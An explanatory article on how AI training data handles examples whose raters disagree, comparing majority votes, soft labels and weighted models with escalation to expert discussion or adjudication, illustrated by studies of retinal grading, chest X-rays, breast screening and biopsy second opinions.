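# Sending contested training examples to discussion or expert review instead of averaging the labels

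## What happens to a training example when its raters disagree

Many AI systems learn from people's judgements about examples. A content filter learns from comments that people have labelled as harassment or harmless, software that reads eye scans learns from scans that doctors have graded, and a chatbot learns from comparisons in which someone has picked the better of two answers. The people who make these judgements, and the AI models that increasingly do the same work, are called raters. Any one rater can be wrong, so developers often collect several labels for each example. These labels often differ, and an example is called contested when independent raters gave it different labels.

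Three raters might separately judge this reply from an online argument: "Nice to see you finally learned to read." Two call it harassment and one does not.

A majority vote labels the reply as harassment in the training data and discards the dissent. If a model gives the reply a probability *q* of being harassment, the usual training penalty is −log *q*, which is smallest when *q* is 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. A developer can instead keep the split as a soft label, which gives each answer a probability, here two thirds for harassment and one third for not harassment. The penalty is then −(2/3) log *q* − (1/3) log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 2/3, so training pushes the model's probability towards the raters' split.

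Voting and soft labels are both forms of aggregation, which combines the existing labels. The alternative is escalation, in which the developer sends the reply to a further, usually more expensive step. A senior reviewer may decide the label (adjudication), the three raters may exchange reasons and vote again (deliberation), or someone may rewrite the instruction that the raters read differently (policy clarification). The developer chooses which examples to escalate with a rule called a trigger, which can be as simple as "any split among three raters". Escalation can add knowledge that the votes do not contain. Whether the developer needs that knowledge depends on how good the vote already is and why the raters split.

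### Measuring a split

Vote entropy measures how divided the raters of a single example are. If a share *p* of the raters chose a given label, that label contributes −*p* log₂ *p*, and the entropy is the sum over all labels. For the 2–1 split it is −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3), or 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits. Unanimous raters give 0, and an even split between two labels gives the maximum of 1. With three raters and two labels, entropy can only be 0 or 0.918, so an entropy trigger escalates the same examples as a rule that escalates any split. Entropy becomes useful with more raters. Among five, a 4–1 split scores 0.72 and a 3–2 split scores 0.97, so a developer could escalate only the 3–2 splits.

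Kappa measures agreement over a whole set of examples, corrected for chance. Suppose two raters each mark 10% of comments as harassment and agree on 90% of all comments. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 82%. Kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. Researchers often name ranges of kappa, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, but Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) point out in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that these ranges are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation. They also stress that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels, since raters can make the same mistake.

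### When the majority is right

If three raters err independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). When each rater is right 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. When each rater is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single rater, and adding raters makes it worse. For example, if each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three raters and 26.7% with nine.

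A less familiar consequence of the same formula is that when three raters split 2–1, the majority is right with probability exactly *p*, the same as a single rater, because one vote on each side cancels. Nearly all the benefit of voting is therefore greater confidence in the unanimous examples, and the two extra labels the developer paid for don't make the contested ones more reliable.

Real datasets mix easy and hard examples. Suppose three raters label each comment, and each rater is right 95% of the time on the nine comments in ten that are easy and 40% of the time on the rest. The majority label is then right on 92.9% of all comments but on only 75% of the contested ones, which make up a fifth of the data. An infallible reviewer who relabeled only the contested comments would cut the error rate from 7.1% to 2.2%. The remaining errors are comments that all three raters gave the same wrong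 label, so review triggered by disagreement can't catch them.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared crowd labels with expert-confirmed answers on six datasets. On one set of everyday photographs with three labels each, the average rater was right 82.1% of the time and the majority 91.2%, close to what the formula predicts. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ten raters labelled each item and averaged 83.6%. The majority reached 89.3%, whereas ten independent raters of that quality would reach about 99% by vote. Either the errors fell on the same items or weak raters supplied many of the labels, and either way the extra votes improved accuracy far less than the formula predicts. On a set of music clips sorted into ten genres, the majority was right less often (69.7%) than the average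 rater (73.3%), though that average may give as much weight to people who labelled a handful of clips as to those who labelled hundreds.

### Weighted votes and soft labels

Averaging can be improved by giving more weight to accurate raters. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene model, proposed in 1979 for errors in doctors' diagnoses. It estimates how often each rater says "harassment" when the comment is harassment, and how often when it is not. Because the true labels are unknown, the procedure typically starts by treating the majority vote as correct and estimating each rater's rates from it. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability of each label, uses the probabilities to re-estimate the rates, and repeats these two steps until the numbers settle.

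The result can go against the majority. Suppose the two raters who called the reply harassment are each right 60% of the time on both harassing and non-harassing replies, the dissenter is right 95% of the time on both, and the two labels are equally common. The odds of harassment are then (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.12. That is a probability of 11%, so the reply gets the dissenter's label.

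How much this helps in practice is disputed. In simulated votes on the classification of retail products, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) gives Dawid-Skene a lead of six to seven percentage points over majority voting. Without adversarial raters in the simulation, the lead was 3.0 to 3.5 points. A simpler scheme with one reliability score per rater gave the same result as majority voting when each item had three votes. Such simulations also assume that a rater's accuracy is the same for every item. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, found that assumption implausible in all seven real datasets they examined. In one set of tweets, the typical rater's accuracy differed by 38 points between positive and negative messages. Dawid-Skene can account for that difference because it estimates a rater's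 accuracy separately for each true label, but it treats all harassing comments as equally easy to recognise. Models that also allowed for the difficulty of each item fitted four of the seven datasets better.

Burrell and Schoenebeck also looked for exceptionally reliable workers in the crowd but mostly found none, with the clear exception of a set of bird photographs. If that holds generally, reweighting raters will uncover little expertise, and a developer who needs an expert has to bring one in. The model also infers reliability largely from agreement with other raters, so someone who is right where most are wrong can look like a poor rater. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that estimated ability may be biased against raters who hold valid minority views.

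A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer instead of selecting one answer. In an example from a shared research competition, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, four raters scored a reply for sarcasm on a six-point scale as 1, 3, 1 and 2. The soft label gives score 1 a probability of 0.5 and scores 2 and 3 a probability of 0.25 each. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained otherwise identical classifiers on majority labels and on soft labels. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on a language task with 100 raters per item, but did not change it significantly on politeness ratings or hard-to-classify photographs. On all three datasets, soft labels moved the model's probabilities closer to the raters' actual split. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty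 in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports a gain of 4.0 to 7.1 points on ambiguous images, beyond the gain from correcting the majority label.

These are good results for examples that really are ambiguous, but a soft label based on only three raters is a crude estimate. If 90% of all possible raters would call the reply harassment, three of them would still split 2–1 in favor of that label about a quarter of the time. A soft label also gives a careless click the same weight as a considered objection.

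### Four reasons for a split

The dissenting rater may simply have pressed the wrong key. Voting works best for slips like this, since they tend to be scattered and other raters outvote them. Adding one more vote or asking the same rater again is usually enough to correct them. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) propose comparing each rater's repeated answers to the same question to separate error from real differences of view. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, cite a finding that raters contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

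A second possibility is that some raters lacked information or skill. Earlier messages might show that the two people arguing are old friends, or the remark might have a meaning that only speakers of a certain dialect recognise. More votes from the same pool do not help here, as the example of the nine raters at 40% shows. The remedy is to supply the missing context or pass the case to someone who knows enough to settle it.

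Raters may disagree because the instructions are unclear. If the instructions define harassment as "insults aimed at a person" and do not mention sarcasm, careful raters can reach opposite answers about a sarcastic comment. A clearer rule settles every similar comment at once, though Klie and colleagues note that changing a guideline may force a project to review or discard existing labels.

Finally, the raters may know the same facts and follow the same rule but still disagree, because one of them thinks mockery is a normal part of public argument. Discussion can identify this difference, but there may be no error to correct. The developer can keep the conflicting labels or decide openly whose judgement the system should follow.

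Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, tried to count such causes. A trained linguist read 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had split 4–1 or 3–2 over whether the text was offensive, and assigned each tweet a main reason for the disagreement. Subjectivity accounted for 66%, ambiguous wording for 20%, missing information for 14%, and sloppy work for only 12 tweets. Sloppy work was rare because the workers were strictly screened, and it would be more common in a careless crowd. The large share for subjectivity calls for some caution, because the linguist inferred the workers' reasons from the text, often only from the tweet's divisive topic, and did not ask them. About 40% of the tweets received more than one cause, and when a second linguist classified a sample of 200, the two agreed with a kappa of only 0.59.

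The scheme also had no category for unclear instructions. One of its most common kinds of subjectivity was swearing, as in a tweet that called the coming second wave of covid "a bitch". Some people find the word offensive wherever it occurs, while others hear only emphasis. A one-line guideline on whether profanity aimed at nobody counts as offensive would probably settle many of these tweets. Xu and Jurgens make the general point that the same text can be clear under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another. The cause of a split therefore depends partly on what the developer has specified, and developers can't identify it from the vote count alone, because a 2–1 result looks the same in all four cases.

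### What published datasets do

For most of the field's history, dataset builders either took a majority vote or did not say how they resolved disagreements. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, collected in late 2022. Among those that had to combine several labels into one, 34% reported majority voting, 14% had someone settle the labels by hand, 1% used a probabilistic method such as Dawid-Skene, and 46% gave no clear account. Only 8% called in extra workers or experts to break ties, a small step towards escalation.

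Voting remains the default, even when the raters are AI models. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines the labels of eleven language models by simple majority, on the grounds that the method is easy to interpret, needs no training data and works well in groups of moderate size. Ties go to the label that comes first alphabetically, so the result is arbitrary for the examples on which the models are most divided.

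Research has moved further from the single consensus label than practice has. Xu and Jurgens trace a shift from models that predict one consensus label to models that predict the labels of individual raters, groups of raters or the full spread of opinion. They find that most of this work attributes disagreement to the raters, and that few methods represent ambiguity in the text or the task.

In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) object to treating raters as "noisy sensors" whose differences are measurement error. They argue that majority voting silences minorities on questions such as toxicity, where the answer depends on who is judging. In one study they cite, changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications. They also criticise kappa, because a team that needs a high agreement score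 can get one by dropping the raters or labels that diverge. They favour methods that preserve the spread of views, and deliberation in which raters give reasons. The review is a thematic reading of the literature and does not test methods against each other. Its case is much stronger for contested social judgements than for tasks such as labelling photographs of birds.

Munir and colleagues also describe a newer arrangement in which a model proposes the label and a person only checks it. People tend to confirm a plausible suggestion, so raters would disagree less often. A system that sends examples to review only when raters disagree would then send fewer of them, though the labels would be no better.

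A developer who wants to revisit old disputes may be unable to. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) notes that only a few datasets in the past included each rater's full labels. If the builders published only the winning label, nobody else can compute a soft label from the data or tell which examples were contested.

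## Specialists who discuss the retinal scans they grade differently

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This disease, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness, but doctors can treat it if they catch it early. Screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, and graders place each photograph on a five-grade scale. The lowest grade means no visible disease. Mild disease means only microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls that look like red dots. Moderate disease shows other signs too, such as small haemorrhages, and in severe disease these signs are extensive. The highest grade, proliferative disease, typically means that fragile new vessels are growing. The line between mild and moderate matters most because patients with moderate or worse disease need to see a specialist. A grader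 may have to draw that line by deciding whether one red dot is a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

Graders often disagree, and earlier studies had measured their agreement at a kappa of 0.40 to 0.65. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared voting with discussion as ways to settle the grade. Three retina specialists first graded 1,958 photographs alone. They then reviewed every photograph on which their grades differed at all, and discussed it face to face until all three agreed. No senior doctor overruled anyone, although medical researchers call this process adjudication.

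### What the vote missed

Of these photographs, 1,813 were clear enough to grade, and 210 showed moderate or worse disease according to the final consensus. Working alone, the specialists had identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of those 210 cases (their sensitivity). A majority vote of their first grades identified 88.1%. The remaining 25 cases were identified only in the discussion, and the majority had found no disease in 22 of them. False alarms were rare, since each specialist cleared more than 99% of the photographs without moderate or worse disease. Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97.

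The specialists' main problem, then, was overlooking things, and voting is a poor way to correct that. If one specialist spots a faint microaneurysm and two miss it, the correct reading is outvoted. In a discussion, the first specialist can point to the dot and the others can look again.

Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. Their majority grade had a sensitivity of 83.8% and differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs. A retina specialist then reviewed each of these for the likely cause of the difference. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of the differences and nearly always made the grade too low. Artifacts accounted for 20% and mostly made the grade too high. For example, a speck of dust on the lens can look like a lesion, and it can mark many photographs from the same camera, so graders who don't recognise it will repeat the mistake. Another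 16% came from confusing microaneurysms with haemorrhages.

Some disagreements among the specialists came from the grading scale, which does not specify, for example, when numerous haemorrhages turn moderate disease into severe disease. The panel resolved many such cases by agreeing on sharper definitions. The specialists said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice.

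All these percentages treat the panel's consensus as correct. This favours the specialists over the ophthalmologists, because the specialists' first grades are scored against a verdict they helped to reach. Krause and colleagues had no independent test, such as a different kind of scan or the patient's later health, to show whether a disputed dot was a microaneurysm. The panel also never discussed photographs on which all three specialists had made the same mistake. The 11.9% measures how far discussion moved the grades, and it is the vote's error rate only if discussion moved them in the right direction. An improvement is plausible for overlooked lesions, because a specialist can check a lesion once a colleague has pointed it out. It is less certain for borderline cases, where the most persuasive member may simply have prevailed.

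### Using a few discussed images to tune a model

Discussion takes too much time to apply to a whole training set. Krause and colleagues trained their model on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary labels from screening-centre graders and ophthalmologists. They reserved discussion for a separate tuning set of 3,737 photographs, about 0.22% as many. They used this set to choose the model's design, including the network architecture, learning rate and input image resolution, rather than to train it directly. A developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on the tuning set, so bad labels there can lead to a bad choice that affects every later prediction.

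The choice of reference labels can affect whether higher image resolution appears to improve a model. In a photograph shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less, whereas at 779 by 779 it fills about seven. Krause and colleagues scored models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased image than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Higher resolution only slightly improved AUC for detecting mild or worse disease when they used the specialists' majority vote as the reference, but it raised AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when they used the consensus grades. If the labels omit faint microaneurysms, detecting them doesn't improve a model's score, and a developer could wrongly conclude that higher resolution doesn't help.

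For moderate or worse disease, AUC rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the final one. The abstract of the journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), gives the starting figure as 0.934. Adjudication doesn't account for the whole gain, because higher resolution alone brought the earlier model to 0.960. The final model also had a newer network, more training images and training on all five grades instead of a single cut-off. No two models in the comparison differ only in their tuning labels, so the contribution of the discussed images is unknown. There is better evidence that consensus grades made it easier to tell which design changes worked. They also gave narrower confidence intervals. Krause and colleagues did not test whether discussing some of the training images would help as well, and left that to later work.

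### Would another panel reach the same grade?

A panel's consensus is a poor reference standard if a second panel would have reached a different one. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) gave 499 photographs to five panels of three retina specialists. One panel discussed its disagreements in person. In the other four, the specialists worked online and took turns reviewing each disputed photograph until their grades matched. Two remote panels recorded only the severity of the disease, and their agreement with the in-person panel had kappas of 0.948 and 0.943. The other two also filled in a rubric about the features in the photograph, and their kappas were 0.921 and 0.963. The rubric panels needed fewer rounds to agree, perhaps because the rubric showed them which feature they disagreed about.

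The records of these discussions can be useful in addition to the grades. Schaekermann's doctoral thesis, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, reports an experiment in which ten medical generalists diagnosed difficult cases more accurately after reading the specialists' arguments.

The almost perfect kappas in the remote study use quadratic weights, which count a two-grade disagreement four times as heavily as a one-grade disagreement. Small disagreements therefore hardly lower the score, even when they decide whether a patient is referred. On the same measure, the majority vote in Krause and colleagues' study scored 0.91 against the consensus while missing 11.9% of the patients who needed referral. Two panels with a kappa of 0.94 could still disagree about a fair number of referrals.

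Results for chest X-rays were less reassuring. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two independent panels of three radiologists read 1,100 images and discuss their disagreements through anonymous online comments. Within each panel, 88% of disagreements ended within two rounds. Agreement between the panels improved much less. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows the group of raters to change, rose from 0.64 to 0.74 for fractures and from 0.30 to 0.44 for fluid in the lungs. It barely changed for three other findings and fell from 0.37 to 0.33 for nodules, where one panel had started answering "maybe" instead of "absent". The panels also reached opposite answers after discussing one image of a possible collapsed lung.

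The difference between fractures and nodules fits the retinal results. A fracture, like a microaneurysm, is easy to miss but fairly easy to confirm once a colleague has pointed to it. For fractures, the panels agreed just as well (0.75) if they skipped the discussion and accepted any finding that at least one reader had reported. A developer whose raters' errors are mostly misses could use that rule instead of discussion, provided false alarms are as rare as they were among the retina specialists. Nodules are harder, because readers can all see the same faint shadow and still have different thresholds for calling it a nodule.

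A reading centre in Wisconsin directly compared voting with adjudication on a finer, twelve-step scale that researchers use in clinical trials. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018), experienced readers graded photographs of 129 eyes by three methods. In the first, two readers graded each eye and a senior reader settled any difference. The second took the majority grade of three or more readers, and the third relied on a single reader. The researchers then repeated each method from the start to see whether it gave the same grade. Weighted kappa exceeded 0.8 for all three and was highest for majority rule, which seems to favour voting.

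However, majority rule left 11% of the eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% for each of the other methods. If the discarded eyes were the difficult ones, majority rule's kappa was high partly because the remaining images were easier to grade. Domalpally and colleagues recommended two readers with adjudication because it had high agreement and lost little data. Their comparison measures only whether a method produces the same grades when repeated.

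### Predicting which images doctors will dispute

Sending an image to discussion or review only when its graders disagree requires at least two grades for every image, which is expensive when most images are easy. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict from the photograph alone whether doctors would disagree. For each photograph with several grades, they computed the probability that two grades drawn at random would differ, which is 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is the share of doctors who chose each grade. For a 2–1 split this is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)², or 4/9. They then divided the photographs into high-disagreement and low-disagreement groups and trained the model to tell them apart.

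An ordinary classifier trained to predict the grades may be uncertain about an image that doctors find easy. The more obvious approach, treating an image as contested when such a classifier spreads its probability over several grades, can therefore go wrong. Suppose two patients' photographs are indistinguishable to the classifier, but the doctors also know the patients' medical histories. Every doctor finds no disease in the first patient and moderate disease in the second. The doctors never disagree, so the right score for both patients is 0. For each patient, a well-trained classifier gives these two grades a probability of one half each, and the formula yields 1 − 1/4 − 1/4, or 1/2, as if the doctors were evenly divided. A model trained on the disagreement scores would predict 0, because both patients' scores in its training data would be 0.

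The classifier averages the doctors' grades over all patients who look alike and then computes disagreement from the average, while the direct model averages the disagreement scores themselves. Because the score is a concave function of the probabilities, the classifier's result is never smaller than the direct model's, by Jensen's inequality. Raghu and colleagues show that the excess equals the variance of each grade's probability among those patients, summed over the grades. In the example, the variance is 1/4 for each of the two grades, which adds up to the error of 1/2. The excess differs from one image to the next, so it can also put images in the wrong order for review.

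The direct model had a small but consistent advantage. The best version predicted disagreement with an AUC of 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best classifier. Raghu and colleagues also tested the models on a separate set of photographs that a panel had discussed. At finding images where the majority of individual doctors differed from the consensus, the direct model scored 81.0% and the best classifier 79.0%. At ranking photographs by how far individual grades fell from the consensus, the direct model did about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the classifier about as well as one based on four.

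Hidden information probably does not fully explain the advantage. The researchers also blurred photographs of house numbers and made the labels noisier as the blur increased, so that the model had access to everything that determined the noise. Direct prediction still scored higher, at 88.0% compared with 75.8%.

A developer with one label per image could use such a model to choose which images a panel should discuss. The model could flag an image even when its raters all agree, if the image resembles others that raters have disputed.

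### Reference standards in 2025 and 2026

Careful discussion is not standard practice, even for commercial eye software. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers the published evidence for 36 products with regulatory approval in Europe, Australia or the United States. Of the 167 datasets used to test diagnostic accuracy, 17% had labels from one grader, 26% from two and 25% from three or more. The studies did not specify the number for the rest. Some teams discussed disagreements until they agreed, while others voted or asked a senior doctor.

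Some studies also still use plain voting when raters often disagree. In an April 2026 study, *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, a 2–1 vote decided the label of 52.7% of 1,018 images. The raters were an experienced surgeon, a surgeon in training and a graduate student, so the two junior raters could outvote the expert.

Adding an adjudicator does not guarantee a better label. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, from October 2026, a senior expert saw three colleagues' labels before making the final decision. The three had split on 45 of 115 cases, and the senior expert sided with the majority every time. Whether the majority was always right or the senior expert deferred to it, a simple majority vote would have produced the same labels. *Staging and Grading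 Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, from September 2026, describes two gum specialists who discussed twelve disputed cases and could not agree on seven. A third specialist settled those seven, but privacy rules restricted this adjudicator to written summaries, while the first two had seen the full charts and X-rays.

An AI model is now often one of the raters whose disagreement triggers a review. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) compared how a model and non-expert staff read stroke patients' records, and sent a random sample of the conflicts to two senior physicians and four medical students. Each physician's vote counted 0.7, and the students' votes counted 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The physicians always prevailed if they agreed with each other; otherwise the students' votes decided the label.

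This kind of trigger has a weakness when the model is also being tested. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, an earlier study of Thailand's national screening programme, accepted a grade without further review if the algorithm and the local grader agreed on it and no specialist had adjudicated the image. Any mistake they shared then counted as a correct answer for both. A heart-tracing study from April 2026, *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, included a safeguard that other studies could copy. A cardiologist settled the tracings on which five emergency doctors had no majority, and also checked a random sample of those the majority had called negative.

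An AI rater can also find errors that people overlook. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked doctors, medical students and AI researchers to look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Of 1,741 passages that made factual claims, the annotators disagreed about 402 and unanimously found an error in only six. GPT-5 flagged another 389 passages, and the researchers sent all of these and a few others to medical experts and professional fact-checkers, who confirmed errors in most of them. When judged only against the labels on which the first annotators had agreed, 2% of GPT-5's flags were correct, compared with 90% when the medical experts' decisions were included.

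The second figure may be somewhat too high, because the experts read GPT-5's comments before giving their final answers and a persuasive comment could have misled them. When two medical experts reviewed the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because they called nearly everything an error and so would often have agreed by chance. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat adjudication as one more perspective on the answers and advise against taking a single judgement as the truth.

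In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that an adjudicator's label is just another expert's opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise. They recommend reporting a model's score separately for each level of expert agreement. On 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, three other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time when at least four of the five had agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five had split 3–2.

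The splits also changed how AI models compared with doctors. At finding medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists beat leading AI models by more than 22 points on the images with the highest agreement, but the models did slightly better on the 3–2 images. An average over all the images can therefore make a weak model look as good as an expert. The argument is convincing where experts use different cutoffs. It applies less well to the retina specialists, because their discussion could add new evidence, such as a lesion that two of the three had not noticed.

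Other researchers now compare reference standards instead of assuming that the newest is the best. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compared labels that experts had assigned from the images, with conflicts resolved, with labels drawn from the original written reports. Of the findings marked positive in the image labels, 59% were negative in the reports, while 40% of the reports' positive findings were negative in the image labels. A model could do well by one standard and badly by the other. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) had a radiologist and two trainees relabel 50 X-rays from a public arthritis dataset, first independently and then by consensus. The study calls the result a "Platinum Standard" but describes it as "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement", and reports its analyses under both the old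 and new labels.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires high-quality data for diagnostic systems but does not define quality for images that experts read differently. Eye specialists have begun to settle some grading questions before anyone labels an image. In *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms* (2026), Domalpally, Chew and colleagues surveyed experts in two rounds about macular degeneration, another common cause of sight loss. The experts agreed on a severity scale, on using cross-sectional scans to identify the main signs, and on when to refer a patient. They did not agree on how to detect changes in the retina's pigment.

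## Second readers in breast cancer diagnosis

Breast screening programmes routinely use a procedure similar to the retina specialists' discussions to decide which women need more tests. Many European programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine it separately, and each decides whether the woman should come back for further imaging (a recall). If they disagree, there is no majority to follow, so a third reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration or consensus.

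In Norway, each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either flags the scan by giving a score of 2 or more, the two discuss it and consult a third if they can't agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed the screenings of 487,118 women. In 7.4% of cases only one radiologist had flagged the scan, and the radiologists dismissed three quarters of these after discussion. They recalled the women in the remaining quarter, which led to 697 cancer diagnoses, 23% of all the cancers found at screening. A programme that recalled only women whom both radiologists had flagged would have missed these 697 cancers.

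The opposite rule is to recall every woman whom either reader flags, which is expensive and frightens many healthy women. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, examined a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration cut the recall rate to 4.08%, lower than the first reader's alone. The second readers found 627 cancers that the first readers had not flagged, or 8.9% of the total. These cancers were smaller than the others and more often confined to the milk ducts, so finding them early may matter somewhat less on average.

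Panels differ in how often they recall women. In *Arbitration cancers*, Garnett (2011) counted 5,635 arbitrations at one English service, of which 27% led to a recall and 128 (about 2%) to a cancer diagnosis. In *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, Robinson and Johnston (2024) found that the panel at a unit in Northern Ireland recalled 38% of 815 women, and that 40 of the 815 (about 5%) had cancer.

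The amount of arbitration also depends on which cases are sent to it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports on two London centres with different rules. One arbitrates only disagreements, which came to 3.9% of scans. The other also arbitrates cases that both readers want to recall, and it sent 11.3% of scans to arbitration. Readers at the second centre flagged more freely, presumably because they knew that a panel would check every recall. At least one reader had flagged 11.2% of the women without cancer there, compared with 6.4% at the first centre. After arbitration the two centres' rates were almost identical, at 3.4% and 3.6%. A review step can therefore change how people label, so the old rate of disagreement may not hold once a developer adds one.

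### Twelve rules for a second opinion on a biopsy

If further imaging still looks suspicious, a doctor takes a tissue sample and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) compared rules for deciding when that pathologist should get a second opinion. It used 6,900 readings from 115 American pathologists, who each classified 60 biopsies from a set of 240. The four possible diagnoses were benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. Three experienced breast pathologists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for every biopsy.

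Elmore and colleagues simulated second opinions by taking every ordered trio of pathologists who had read the same biopsy, about 5.1 million trios in all, and applying each rule to the three readings. When a rule called for a second opinion, the first diagnosis stood if the second reading matched it. If the two differed, the third reading decided, and if all three differed, the middle diagnosis was used. This amounts to a majority vote that skips the third reading when the first two agree.

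| Who gets a second opinion | Diagnoses that differ from the reference |
|---|---|
| No one | 24.7% |
| Every biopsy | 18.1% |
| Biopsies for which the first pathologist wants one or laboratory policy requires one | 19.2% |
| Biopsies first read as invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| No one, low-volume pathologists only | 26.4% |
| No one, high-volume pathologists only | 21.5% |
| Every biopsy, high-volume pathologists throughout | 14.3% |

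High-volume pathologists read at least ten breast biopsies a week. Six more rules fell between 19.2% and 23.9%. Under two of them, a biopsy got a second reading if the first diagnosis was atypia or worse, or DCIS or worse. Two others depended on whether the first pathologist rated the biopsy borderline or difficult. The last two depended only on the pathologist's wish for a second opinion or only on the laboratory's policy.

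Most American laboratories with a second-opinion policy have adopted the weakest rule, which calls for a second reading when the first finds invasive cancer. Pathologists misread invasive cancer only 3.9% of the time, so a second reading finds little to correct, and the small improvement was not statistically significant. Laboratories may still want the check because a false diagnosis of invasive cancer leads to serious treatment, but checking diagnoses where mistakes are serious doesn't necessarily find many mistakes. When every first reading of atypia or worse got a second opinion, the share of benign biopsies with too severe a diagnosis fell from 12.9% to 6.0%. But when only serious diagnoses trigger a second opinion, a cancer that the first pathologist called benign never reaches a second reader.

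The pathologists' own doubts were a better guide to which biopsies needed a second opinion. Selecting biopsies by those doubts and laboratory policy together achieved 5.5 of the 6.6 percentage points of improvement expected from reviewing every biopsy. The pathologists wanted a second opinion on 35% of their readings, and on about two thirds of those they had classified as atypia. Second opinions also reduced errors on biopsies that the first pathologist had not found difficult, so confidence did not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

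Experience also made a large difference. Second opinions helped high-volume pathologists about as much as everyone else, cutting their error rate by 7.2 points, and much of their lead after second opinions came from their better first readings. Errors fell most when a low-volume pathologist read first and high-volume colleagues gave the second and, if necessary, third opinions. A laboratory that can't have specialists read everything could use them this way.

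Atypia remained hard to diagnose. Single pathologists misclassified 52.2% of atypia biopsies, and the rate stayed above 34% under every rule. With two labels, voting increases errors when raters are right less than half the time. It helped here because there are four ordered labels and mistakes about atypia can go either way. If one pathologist calls an atypia biopsy benign, one calls it atypia and one calls it DCIS, the middle diagnosis is correct. All three readings differed on 12% of the atypia cases.

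Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult biopsies, so the overall error rates are higher than in ordinary practice. The pathologists saw only one slide per case and didn't know their colleagues' diagnoses. In a real laboratory, a second pathologist often knows the first diagnosis and may defer to it, which would make second opinions less useful than in the simulation. Discussion could make them more useful, as it did for the retinal scans.

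### A risk score that decides how many radiologists read a scan

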